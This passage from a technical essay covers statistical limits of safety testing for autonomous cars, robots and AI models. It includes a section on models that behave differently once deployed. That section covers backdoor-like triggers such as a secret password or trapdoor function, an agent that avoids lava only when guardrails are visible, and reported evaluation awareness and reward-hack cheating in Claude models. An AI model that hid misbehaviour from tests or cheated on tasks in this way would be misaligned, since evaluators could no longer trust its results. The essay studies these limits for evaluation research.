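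How much this matters depends on k. When k is below 1, the side the tester missed is the more likely one, and the estimate can be too low by orders of magnitude. When k is 1, the estimate is half the true risk, and when k is well above 1, it is nearly right. The variance still grows exponentially for any k below 3, because an extremely rare sample from the missed side would have an extremely large weight.

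In this example the tester chose q badly, but automatic methods can make the same mistake. Arief and colleagues tried the cross-entropy search, which Zhao and colleagues used for cut-ins, on a two-dimensional problem whose failure set has two separate corners. The probabilities were extremely small, 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ in one case. The researchers knew the failure set, so they could compute accurate reference values. The search adjusted a single normal distribution, and it found one corner and missed the other. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though their apparent relative error was below 5% in most cases.

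They also tested adaptive splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones, such as the chance that a gap shrinks below ten metres and the chance that it then shrinks below five. At each stage it keeps the most dangerous runs and creates variations of them. Its estimates were 30 to 40% too low.

The cross-entropy search did well when it could adjust a mixture of two normal distributions. The original error therefore came from a poor choice of distribution, which a careful engineer might have avoided, but only by knowing or guessing that there were two corners. In a second problem, failures surrounded a five-dimensional ball, with a total probability of about 1.2 in 100 million. Mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions all underestimated this probability. Adding components reduced the error, but by 20,000 samples the apparent relative errors were already small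 enough that the estimates looked sound.

Arief and colleagues also simulated an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the lead car's throttle. Splitting and the single-distribution search gave stable estimates of the crash risk, but both were lower than the estimate from a mixture of 64 distributions, and the researchers conclude that both were too low. This is weaker evidence than the two-dimensional case, since nobody knew the true risk and 10,000 plain random tests produced no crash. The researchers propose learning an outer boundary for the failures, assuming that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails.

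### How many tests does a given q need?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general answer in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

They prove that estimating averages under p from samples of q takes about e^D samples, provided that ln(p/q) stays fairly close to its mean. For the relative error of a small failure probability, the divergence has to be measured from p_C, the distribution of scenarios given that they fail:

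D = Σ p_C(x) ln(p_C(x)/q(x)), where p_C(x) = φ(x)p(x)/r*

If q is p, e^D is 1/r*, about the number of plain random tests needed to see one failure. If q is p_C, the ideal distribution, e^D is 1. When the risk is one in a million and q makes every failing scenario a thousand times more likely, e^D is 1,000. For the robot with two weak sides, e^D is about 4 × 10¹³, compared with 739 for plain random testing. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates of the number of tests needed, and a tester who wants 20% accuracy needs a multiple of them.

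The theorem bounds the error on both sides of this threshold. With n = e^(D+t) tests, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln(p_C/q) > D + t/2)

where P is the probability for a scenario drawn from p_C. With only n = e^(D−t) tests, the chance that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − a of the true risk is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln(p_C/q) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − a)

If ln(p_C/q) is rarely far from its mean, both expressions become small as t increases. An importance-sampling estimate with far too few tests is therefore almost certain to be too low, which makes the system look safer than it is. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the remaining gap between the two bounds with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

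The divergence adds up over independent disturbances, so a poor choice of q becomes much more costly in long runs. Suppose a run has 100 moments at which a gust of wind may occur, each with a nominal probability of 10%, and the tester raises this to 30% in the hope of provoking failures. If gusts do cause the failures, that may work well. But if the failures have nothing to do with wind, each moment adds

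0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.116

to the divergence. Over 100 moments this multiplies the number of tests by e^11.6, or about 110,000, compared with plain random testing. The actual factor could be some fifty times larger or smaller, because the logarithm of the weight varies by about 4 from run to run. With only ten moments the factor would be about 3.

The tester may be able to notice the problem by checking the weights, p(x)/q(x). Their average over all tests, including passes, has an expected value of 1. In the robot example, the average is usually well below 1 after 10,000 tests, which suggests that the samples have missed much of p. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a related check, an effective sample size that falls when a few samples have most of the weight.

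But these checks don't depend on which tests fail. The same q would be an excellent choice for a robot that falls only when pushed from the right, yet the weights would trigger the same warning, because a good q should put little probability on scenarios where nothing goes wrong. Unless the tester samples a push below −3, the two robots produce identical results, so no diagnostic calculated from those results can tell them apart. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance observed in the samples, which is how the tester in the robot example got such a narrow interval.

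### Why large speed-ups are still possible

Researchers have measured large speed-ups on particular systems. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning, some driving a simulated car and others keeping a simulated humanoid upright. They trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, and used it to choose the tests. Plain random testing typically needed 198 times as many tests to find a first failure of the driving controller, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid controller.

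The speed-ups for estimating the risk were much smaller. To get within a factor of 3 of the true risk at 95% confidence, the method needed 750 tests instead of 11,000 for driving (14 times fewer), and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer). Finding one failure takes only one good guess, but estimating the risk requires accounting for every kind of failure that contributes much to the total.

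Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below a tenth of a second, which happened in about one run in 10,000. They first ran adaptive splitting, then trained an importance sampler on the failures it found. Even with the splitting runs counted, the variance was about 100 times lower than with plain random testing. But for events more common than about one in a thousand, plain random testing was more efficient than splitting.

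These results are consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to methods whose guarantees hold for every system. In both studies, the tester had information that a black box would not provide and used it to choose a q close to the ideal one for the system under test.

The final humanoid controller failed about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to supply enough examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on failures of earlier, weaker versions. They assume that these versions fail in related ways, and acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final controller's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Norden and colleagues used a graded measure of danger instead of pass or fail, so that near misses could guide the search towards failures. This works only if near misses surround the failures, but in the faulty car, the cells next to the faulty one can look ordinary.

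Both teams checked their results against plain random testing and found that their methods worked on those systems, but such checks take many runs. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used 20 million plain random runs to measure the risk that their method estimated in 15,000. Their main comparison counts an estimate as correct if it is within a factor of 3, so an estimate that missed half the risk would still pass, although they report similar results with other tolerances. The reference value for OpenPilot came from about 160,000 runs, which would be expected to produce only 16 failures, too few to rule out a moderate underestimate.

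OpenPilot's failures also show that ordinary conditions can create a hidden failure region. Some crashes happened when direct sunlight blinded the camera. The vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. A tester who focused on short gaps between cars and left the sun's position to chance could easily have missed this failure.

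Methods that learn during testing can also narrow their search too far. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained a failure predictor on the results of the tests it selected. Over 150,000 tests in a simulated pursuit game, the share of flagged scenarios that failed rose from 6% to 35%, but the share of all failures that the predictor flagged fell from 56% to 10%. The share of failures flagged also fell in a walking task, from 41% to 4%, though it rose slightly in a navigation task.

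Their remedy is to draw a fixed fraction λ of the tests from p and let the predictor choose the rest. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so even with a useless predictor the tester needs at most about 1/λ times as many tests as plain random testing. When half the tests came from p, the predictor still flagged 42% of failures in the pursuit game and 45% in the walking task at the end. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running plain random testing alongside the faster method and using the random-testing estimate if random testing finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests.

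If a fifth of the tests on the robot with two weak sides are drawn from p, 10,000 tests have a 93% chance of including at least one fall from the left. A single such fall raises the estimate from 3.4 in a million to about 500 in a million. This works because the weakness has a probability of over one in a thousand, so plain random testing finds it easily. For a hidden region with a probability of one in a million, the zero-failure rule requires about 3 million passes among the tests drawn from p, or 15 million tests in all if a fifth are still drawn from p.

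## AI models that may behave differently once deployed

Drawing some tests from p protects against hidden failures only if p is the actual distribution of scenarios in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, but whose owner lives in a snowy region and drives in snow on nearly every trip. Another example is a language model (a program that generates text) that is tested on few toxic prompts, but has some users who write toxic prompts most of the time.

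Srivastava uses "trigger" to mean a condition that changes the system's behaviour. The trigger occurs with probability ε in testing and with a larger probability δ in use. (Earlier formulas used δ for the chance of error.) The loss gap L is the difference in average loss with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail outcomes, L = 1 means the system always fails when the trigger is present and never fails otherwise.

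A system's behaviour could change when it encounters snow, or a sign that nobody is testing it any more. The mathematics is the same whether the change comes from a gap in training or from something that resembles deception.

### What random tests can miss

As in the example of the two cars, the proof compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, m independent tests all miss the trigger, and the tester must then report the same risk for both systems. But their true risks in use differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. With identical results, the tester can do no better than guess which side is right, and is wrong half the time. For at least one of the two systems, the expected error therefore satisfies

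error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

however the tester calculates the estimate.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 and in half of all use, and L is 1. The probability that 1,000 tests all miss it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, so the expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.11. A slightly sharper argument doubles this bound to about 0.23, because any estimate's distances from the two true risks add up to at least δL and so average at least δL/2.

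The unsafe system will most likely pass all thousand tests. If tests and use followed the same distribution, the zero-failure rule would then put its risk below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Its actual risk in use is 50%. The faulty car discussed earlier had a failure region small enough to escape the tests, but that region was also small in use. Here, the failure region is 5,000 times more likely to come up in use than in testing.

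More tests help. About 3/ε of them, or 30,000, have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, but a tester who doesn't know ε can't tell whether 30,000 is enough.

The bound assumes that the tester has no access to scenarios from actual use. Ten such scenarios would expose the unsafe system in this example with a probability of 99.9%. Srivastava also notes that the proof constructs a worst case and doesn't show that typical trained models have such triggers.

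### When the tester can choose any input

A tester who thinks snow might matter can take the car to a snowy road. The bound above doesn't apply to this tester, because it covers only tests drawn at random from a fixed distribution. For testers who may choose any input in the light of earlier results, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound:

error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller than before.

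Srivastava scatters a trigger over all possible inputs to hide it from a tester who can choose any input. A randomly chosen function gives each input a number between 0 and 1, and the trigger is present wherever that number is below ε. The function is a polynomial with m random coefficients, which makes the numbers for any m inputs independent. Earlier results therefore don't help the tester choose the next input, and each new test has a probability ε of hitting the trigger.

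But a trigger scattered in this way is no more common in use than in testing, because on average it takes up a fraction ε of any distribution fixed in advance, including the distribution of scenarios in use. The expected difference in risk is εL instead of δL, which makes this the same case as the hidden failure region in the previous section. The trigger can be rare for this tester and common in use only if the environment of use contains something that the tester can't produce.

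Srivastava constructs such a case from a trapdoor one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair (x, y), and the model misbehaves when H(y) = x. If the tester picks pairs of n-bit numbers at random, the chance of a match is 2^(−n). Once the model is deployed, someone with the key computes a matching y for every x, so the trigger is always present and δ is 1. A tester with realistic computing power has almost no chance of telling the model from a safe one.

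This result assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which cryptographers commonly assume but have not proved. It also assumes that the tester can't compute H even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could choose any y, compute H(y) and submit the matching pair.

If H is secret anyway, a much simpler design has the same effect. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a secret 128-bit password, and every input in use contains it. A billion tests would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding the password, and this calculation needs no unproved assumption. The gap between δ and ε therefore comes more from information that is present in use but unavailable to the tester than from computational difficulty. Such information can be present without sabotage, because ordinary use is full of details that a tester may fail to reproduce, such as next year's news or a payment that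 really goes through.

In Srivastava's last main result, the tester has access to the model's internals and can use a probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the trigger is present. Suppose the probe is right for 90% of inputs with the trigger and 90% of inputs without it, and flags 18% of a sample from actual use. Correcting for its mistakes gives the true share of inputs with the trigger as (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8, or 10%.

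Estimating the risk also requires the failure rates with and without the trigger. Srivastava gives a sample size that depends on the probe's accuracy instead of ε, but the correction for these failure rates is not always right. In this example, if the model failed whenever the trigger was present and never otherwise, the formula would put its failure rate with the trigger at 56% instead of 100%. The method also needs a sample from actual use. A tester who has one and can recognise failures from the model's outputs could run the system on it and count the failures. A probe is more useful when harm is hard to recognise from the outputs.

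### Why it isn't enough to limit a model's size

Requiring a system to be small or simple doesn't exclude hidden failures, even though a failure set scattered by a random polynomial may seem too contrived for a real system. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn n input bits into a single output bit. An output of 1 counts as a failure, and the tester has to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M.

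The tester may choose the inputs in any way, but no method with T tests can succeed with a probability of at least 2/3 for every circuit if

T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

This holds even when the size of the circuits is limited to a fixed multiple of n.

To prove this, Wu and colleagues read each input as a whole number between 0 and 2^n − 1. With probability 1/2 the circuit never fails, and otherwise it fails on 2M + 1 consecutive numbers, starting at a random point. The tests have at most about a 1/4 chance of including any of those numbers. If they include none, every test passes, and no single estimate can be within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. The tester is therefore wrong with probability at least about 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The failing circuit only has to check whether its input lies between two fixed numbers, which takes a few gates per bit.

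With 64-bit inputs and M set to 1,000, two quadrillion tests are too few, even though the failing circuit needs only a few hundred gates. In ordinary software, the input might be the date, and the failing inputs might be the dates in one week next year.

If all inputs were equally likely in use, 2,001 failures among 2⁶⁴ inputs would hardly matter, and plain random testing would correctly estimate the risk as very small. The failures matter when use is concentrated on inputs that the tests never reached, as it would be during that week.

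Some other classes of simple systems are very easy to test. A parity function selects some of the input bits and outputs whether an odd number of them are ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten random tests. If a tester knows that a system computes some parity function, and it passes all ten, the tester can claim at 99.9% confidence that it is correct on every input, and therefore under any distribution of inputs in use.

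Testing is harder for the circuit class because a circuit can be wrong on one small stretch of inputs and right everywhere else, whereas a parity function that is wrong anywhere must be wrong on half of all inputs. The difficulty doesn't depend on how many systems the class contains, since there are 2⁶⁴ parity functions of 64 bits, slightly more than the number of failing circuits in the proof.

### Testing for several environments at once

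A tester who knows nothing about the system can still make progress by finding out where people will use it. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a car in K cities, each with a known distribution of cut-ins, and needs to estimate the risk in every one. Wu and colleagues prove that keeping the error in each city to at most τ requires, in the worst case, on the order of K/τ² tests, which is roughly as many as testing for each city separately. In their worst case, the cities have no scenarios in common, so a result from one gives no information about another.

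When the distributions overlap, the same tests can serve all the cities. The tester uses importance sampling with a single distribution q and, for each city i, weights the outcomes by pᵢ(x)/q(x). The cost depends on the variance of the weights, which is also called the χ² divergence:

χ²(pᵢ‖q) = Σ q(x) (pᵢ(x)/q(x) − 1)²

For any given q, one city has the largest divergence. The χ² radius V is the smallest value to which the tester can reduce that largest divergence by choosing q well. The number of tests needed is then at most of order

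(1 + V) ln(K/β) / τ²

where β is the accepted chance that the error exceeds τ in any city. To achieve this, the tester divides the results into blocks, averages each block and reports the median of the averages, which prevents a few very large weights from spoiling the estimate.

Suppose there are 100 cities, q is the average of their distributions, and no cut-in is more than twice as common in any city as in the average. Then no weight exceeds 2, and V is at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,659 tests are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 in all 100 cities at once, with 95% confidence. Testing each city separately to the same standard would take 41,500 tests.

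The same calculation shows how much the tester in the snow example would gain from knowing about the snow. Suppose the distributions in testing and in use differ only in how often snow occurs, with a frequency of ε = 0.0001 in testing and δ = 0.5 in use. If all tests come from the original testing distribution, 1 + χ² is about 2,500. If the tester draws half the tests from each distribution, 1 + χ² is at most 2.

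One set of tests can even cover infinitely many environments. In the earlier example, a run has 100 moments at which a gust of wind may occur. For the case where the probability of a gust is unknown, Wu and colleagues choose a q that covers every possible probability. The number of tests then grows only with the square root of the number of moments, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 100 moments, a suitable q keeps every weight below 14.

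Some dependence on the number of environments is unavoidable, because some families of K environments require on the order of ln(K)/τ² tests even when V is at most 1. Wu and colleagues also prove that a tester who draws independently from a single distribution q needs at least on the order of V/τ² tests, provided that no environment makes very rare scenarios vastly more likely than q does. They leave open whether the bound holds without that condition. An environment that differs from q only in a tiny region can have an enormous χ² divergence from q, even though that region adds almost nothing to the risk.

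### Assumptions that link testing to use

The χ² method accounts for differences in how often scenarios occur in testing and in use, but it still assumes that the system responds to the same scenario the same way in both. But the state s in the testing model includes everything observable, including any sign that the run is a test, and f can respond to that sign. If every test contains such a sign and real use never does, the distributions of states in testing and in use don't overlap.

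*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes the missing premise as a stationarity assumption, that the system follows the same policy, or a sufficiently similar one, in evaluation and deployment. Without this assumption, systems that behave very differently in deployment can produce the same test results, and no finite number of tests can determine which one the tester has.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example in which a simulated agent crosses a grid that contains lava. Guardrails are visible during evaluation and absent afterwards. An agent that takes the safe route when it detects guardrails, and the shortcut through the lava when it doesn't, will pass every evaluation. Passing therefore shows only that the agent is one of a group that behave identically under evaluation, some of which are unsafe.

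We can quantify the linking assumption with κ, the most by which the system's failure probability in use exceeds its failure probability in otherwise identical tests. If 185 tests give a failure rate of r̂, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the risk in use is at most r̂ + 0.1 + κ. More tests can shrink the 0.1, but they give no information about κ, because none of them are runs from actual use. Singh (2026) likewise points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that using statistical bounds to justify deployment requires a further argument about behaviour after the assessment ends.

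That argument could draw on evidence about the system's design or internals, or on observations after release. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) constructs a family of failures that no certificate calculated from a model's sampled predictions can detect in advance. Its theorem doesn't cover monitors that read the model's structure or detectors that examine inputs after deployment, so either might still find these failures.

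For language models, κ also depends on how closely the tested system matches the deployed one. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) treats deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the software around it (such as its prompts, memory and tools), and the context in which people use it. If a company tests the model alone and then connects it to new tools, the f it releases is different from the f it tested.

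### Do models behave differently when they detect a test?

Before Anthropic released its language model Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), drawing on the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

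This makes it harder to assume that models can't distinguish tests from real use, but it doesn't provide a value for ε or δ. If a model failed whenever it didn't raise the possibility of a test, ε would be about 4%, and 74 tests would have a 95% chance of including such a run. Srivastava's bound is a problem for testers only when the trigger is much rarer than that, as it might be if the model misbehaved only when it had firm evidence of real use. The 96% figure also doesn't show how often the model raises the possibility of a test in real use. If it did so in 96% of real conversations too, it could not use its suspicion to distinguish them from tests.

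A model that knows it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted it in opposite directions.

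In a small experiment, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, changed in the more worrying direction, cheating less when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated by taking a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single artificial environment. If real use resembled the runs without the extra line, testing with the line would understate the rate of cheating by 27 percentage points, far more than the sampling error that 185 tests allow.

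In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Measuring that effect would help, but an experiment that adds or removes signs of testing still compares one kind of test with another. It can bound κ only if the runs without those signs are close enough to real use.

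## Guarantees from a bound on the worst risk in a declared class

Even if a system behaves the same way in testing and in use, hidden failures prevent any fast method from working for every system. Capito and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to a declared class F, such as all the vehicles in a testing programme. The tester needs to know only one thing about this class, a worst-case risk bound r̄ that no system in it exceeds:

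r̄ = max over f in F of Σ p(x) φ_f(x)

Here φ_f(x) is 1 if system f fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise. Capito and colleagues use this bound to try to make importance sampling repeatable within a budget fixed in advance.

### Why repeated tests disagree

The Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment (NADE), a traffic simulation, was the importance-sampling test that gave 100 different estimates in 100 runs. The car that needed nearly 90,000 tests in its longest run generally drove better than the two cars that never needed more than about 4,000.

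Testing with NADE stops when the estimate reaches a given relative error. This takes a roughly fixed number of failures, so the less often a car fails, the more tests its maker has to run.

Stopping when the observed variance is small also has a more basic flaw. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any threshold there is a number of tests by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever p, q and the system are. But for some choices of p and q, an accurate estimate needs far more tests than that. The number in the proof is about 10³⁰³ for a threshold of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle and doesn't predict when a real test will go wrong.

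Capito and colleagues define the two properties that they want as follows. A method is β-repeatable if two exercises on the same system give exactly the same result with probability at least 1 − β:

P(r̂₁ = r̂₂) ≥ 1 − β

A method is γ-reliable for the class F if it is β-repeatable and never uses more than γ tests on any system in F. Neither property requires accuracy. A method that always reports 0.5 without running a test has both, so the tester must also require the error to stay below some τ.

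Exact agreement is a demanding standard. If two exercises each run 185 plain random tests on a system with a risk of 0.3, their estimates will usually be similar but have only about a 5% chance of being identical.

### Rounding the results

Rounding makes two estimates more likely to agree. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width α and reports the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate. However, if the true risk lies right beside a boundary, two very accurate estimates will fall on opposite sides of it about half the time, and more testing won't prevent this.

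Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, solve this problem by shifting all the boundaries by the same random amount between 0 and α. Both exercises must use the same shift. If their two estimates are at most 2τ′ apart, the chance that a boundary falls between them is at most 2τ′/α, wherever the true risk lies. Capito and colleagues suggest that, in a certification programme, a regulator could draw the shift once and share it with the testing laboratories as a secret code.

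Rounding adds up to α/2 to the error, so wide intervals make agreement more likely but the result less accurate. Let δ be the chance that an estimate misses the truth by more than τ′. Impagliazzo and colleagues balance the two effects by choosing

α = 2τ/(1 + β − 2δ) and τ′ = τ(β − 2δ)/(1 + β − 2δ)

The total error τ′ + α/2 is then τ, and two exercises disagree with probability at most 2τ′/α + 2δ = β. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2τ′²) plain random tests are enough. An error of 0.1 at 99% confidence takes 265 tests. Also requiring a 60% chance that two exercises agree raises the number to about 3,500, and requiring a 90% chance raises it to about 48,000.

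Many of these extra tests are unavoidable. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that any β-repeatable method needs at least on the order of 1/(τ²β²) tests to tell a risk of 1/2 + τ from one of 1/2 − τ. High confidence need not require many more. Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Composition*, divide the data into a repeatable part and an ordinary part, and only the ordinary part has to achieve a low chance of error. The number of tests needed for high confidence therefore adds to the number needed for repeatability instead of multiplying it.

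Banihashem and colleagues' main result concerns testers who estimate several risks and want the whole report to be repeatable. If k estimates each have a probability β of changing, the chance that at least one changes can be close to kβ. The obvious correction takes about k² times as many tests as a single estimate. They reduce the factor to about k, apart from logarithmic terms, when the tester chooses all k questions in advance. They also prove that the factor k² is unavoidable if later questions may depend on earlier answers.

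### A theorem for importance sampling

Capito and colleagues combine this rounding with Chatterjee and Diaconis's bound on the error of importance sampling. Their Algorithm 3 takes p, q, r̄, the permitted error τ and the permitted chance of disagreement β. It first calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, measured from p, then increases a number c from zero until

r̄ · [e^(−c/4) + 2√P(ln(p/q) > D + c/2)] ≤ βτ/(1 + β)

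where P is the probability for a scenario drawn from p. The tester then runs n = e^(D+c) tests with scenarios from q, and rounds the weighted estimate using intervals of width α = 2τ/(1 + β).

A smaller r̄ makes the condition easier to meet, so c can be smaller. A larger D requires more tests, because q represents p less well. The method is γ-reliable if e^(D+c) is no larger than the budget γ. None of these quantities depends on which system in the class the tester has, so the tester knows the number of tests before starting, which isn't possible with NADE's stopping rule.

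In their first experiment, Capito and colleagues compared three controllers for keeping a simulated pendulum upright after a push that gave it a speed of up to 0.9 m/s in either direction. With r̄ = 0.3, τ = 0.1 and β = 0.4, Algorithm 3 prescribed 145,800 tests. Over 100 runs on each controller, it returned the same value every time for a given controller, within 0.1 of the true risk. Importance sampling with the usual stopping rule gave scattered results, and the number of tests varied between runs.

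The true risks came from simulating pushes at intervals of 0.002 m/s, which takes only about 900 simulations. For a problem with one variable and a simple response, a grid like this needs far fewer simulations than either sampling method.

The second experiment used Rabbit, a planar walking robot, with one controller based on a model of walking and another trained by reinforcement learning. The robot walked at up to 1 m/s in either direction while being disturbed by a periodic force, with its magnitude set between −20 and 80 newtons. With r̄ = 0.35, τ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the method required 10,939 tests. All 35 runs of the method on each controller agreed, and the learned controller was found to be riskier. When Capito and colleagues compared 35 results for each controller from the usual method, 35 of the 1,225 possible pairs ranked the controllers in the opposite order.

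This second experiment permitted an error of 0.2, which is a very low standard for accuracy. If the risk is known to be at most 0.35, a tester can report 0.175 every time without running any tests, and be off by at most 0.175. The rounding intervals were also about 0.29 wide, so two controllers on opposite sides of a boundary would appear to differ in risk by at least 0.14, even if their true risks were almost equal.

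### Does the proof work?

The proof has two errors. Chatterjee and Diaconis's inequality multiplies the term in square brackets by √E_p[φ²]. φ is either 0 or 1, so φ² equals φ and this factor is √r*, which is at most √r̄. Capito and colleagues replace it with r̄, which is smaller than √r̄ whenever r̄ is below 1. For r̄ = 0.3, the factor should be 0.55.

The difference matters because the main term shrinks only as e^(−c/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many tests. If the term with the square root of P is negligible, using √r̄ multiplies the number of tests by 1/r̄². This factor is about 11 for the pendulum, for a total of 1.6 million tests, and about 8 for Rabbit, for a total of 89,000.

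The other mistake is in the confidence level. Capito and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance of an error above τ by 2e^(−2nτ²). This form of the inequality requires every outcome to be between 0 and 1, but in importance sampling a failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x), which can be much larger than 1. If the weights can reach 10, the correct exponent is 100 times smaller, and if they have no upper limit, the inequality doesn't apply.

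The last line of the algorithm also wrongly omits the random shift from the reported midpoint, so the reported value can be more than α/2 from the estimate. Reporting the actual midpoint corrects this.

The repeatability claim still holds once √r̄ replaces r̄. The chance that a boundary separates two estimates is at most the distance between them divided by α, so bounding the average distance is enough. If each estimate has an average error of at most τ′ = βτ/(1 + β), two estimates are on average at most 2τ′ apart, and a boundary separates them with probability at most 2τ′/α = β. The average error of the reported value is at most τ′ + α/2 = τ. The corrected theorem therefore guarantees repeatability and a small average error, but not the near-certain accuracy claimed for individual exercises.

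Plain random testing provides the same two guarantees with far fewer tests. Its average error is at most √(1/(4n)), so the pendulum settings require 307 tests. This holds for every system and does not require r̄. For importance sampling, a similar calculation replaces 1/4 with a bound on the variance of the weighted outcomes, such as 1 + χ²(p‖q). *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses this χ² divergence in both necessary and sufficient conditions for accurate estimates of bounded quantities.

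Capito and colleagues report that, at similar accuracy, Algorithm 3 is generally more efficient than the distribution-free method from Impagliazzo and colleagues. At the pendulum settings, however, the simplified formula they quote for the distribution-free method gives only about 7,300 tests at 99% confidence, a twentieth of what Algorithm 3 prescribes. They may have required both methods to match the theorem's error probability for Algorithm 3, which is 2e^(−2916) for the pendulum. The distribution-free method would need 3.6 million tests to match that probability, but the probability comes from the faulty use of Hoeffding's inequality. They advise using whichever method needs fewer tests, which here is the distribution-free method.

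Even without these errors, the theorem could not show that importance sampling saves tests. The divergence D is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The term with P also disappears then, so e^(D+c) is smallest when the tester uses plain random testing. For the pendulum, Algorithm 3 would then prescribe about 12,200 tests instead of 145,800. The formula has to cover every system with a risk of at most r̄, including those that fail where q rarely samples, so it can't prescribe fewer tests for a q that suits one system.

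### What the bound is worth

A worst-case risk bound is more useful in plain random testing. A pass-or-fail outcome has variance r*(1 − r*), which is small if failures are known to be rare, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible value, 1/4. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account, but *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that it requires an upper bound on that variance. For r̄ up to 1/2, the declared class supplies one, r̄(1 − r̄). The number of tests is then

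n = ln(2/δ) · [2r̄(1 − r̄) + 2τ/3] / τ²

The table gives the number of tests at 95% confidence when the permitted error is a tenth of r̄.

| Worst-case risk r̄ | Permitted error τ | Tests, using r̄ | Tests, without r̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 6,900 | 18,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 75,500 | 1.84 million |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 762,000 | 184 million |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 762 million | 184 trillion |

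The bound reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of roughly 1/(4r̄), which grows as the declared class becomes safer. But if the permitted error remains a tenth of r̄, the number of tests still rises in proportion to 1/r̄.

The bound also reduces the number of tests needed for a repeatable decision. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (2025) considers how to decide repeatably whether a failure rate is at most p₀ or at least q₀, where the two differ by g. The number of tests is of order q₀/(g²β²) in the worst case, but only q₀/(g²β) on average for a method that can stop early, and no method can improve on either by more than a constant factor. When the rates are around 1%, q₀ is about 0.01, so the number of tests is a small fraction of the number needed for rates near one half.

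If the declared bound is wrong, plain random testing will often reveal the mistake. Suppose r̄ is 0.01 but the car's true risk is 0.05. After 75,500 tests, the chance of an error above 0.001 is about 21% instead of the guaranteed 5%. But the tester will have seen nearly 3,800 failures, about five times as many as a risk of 0.01 would typically produce, and will know that the car doesn't belong to the class.

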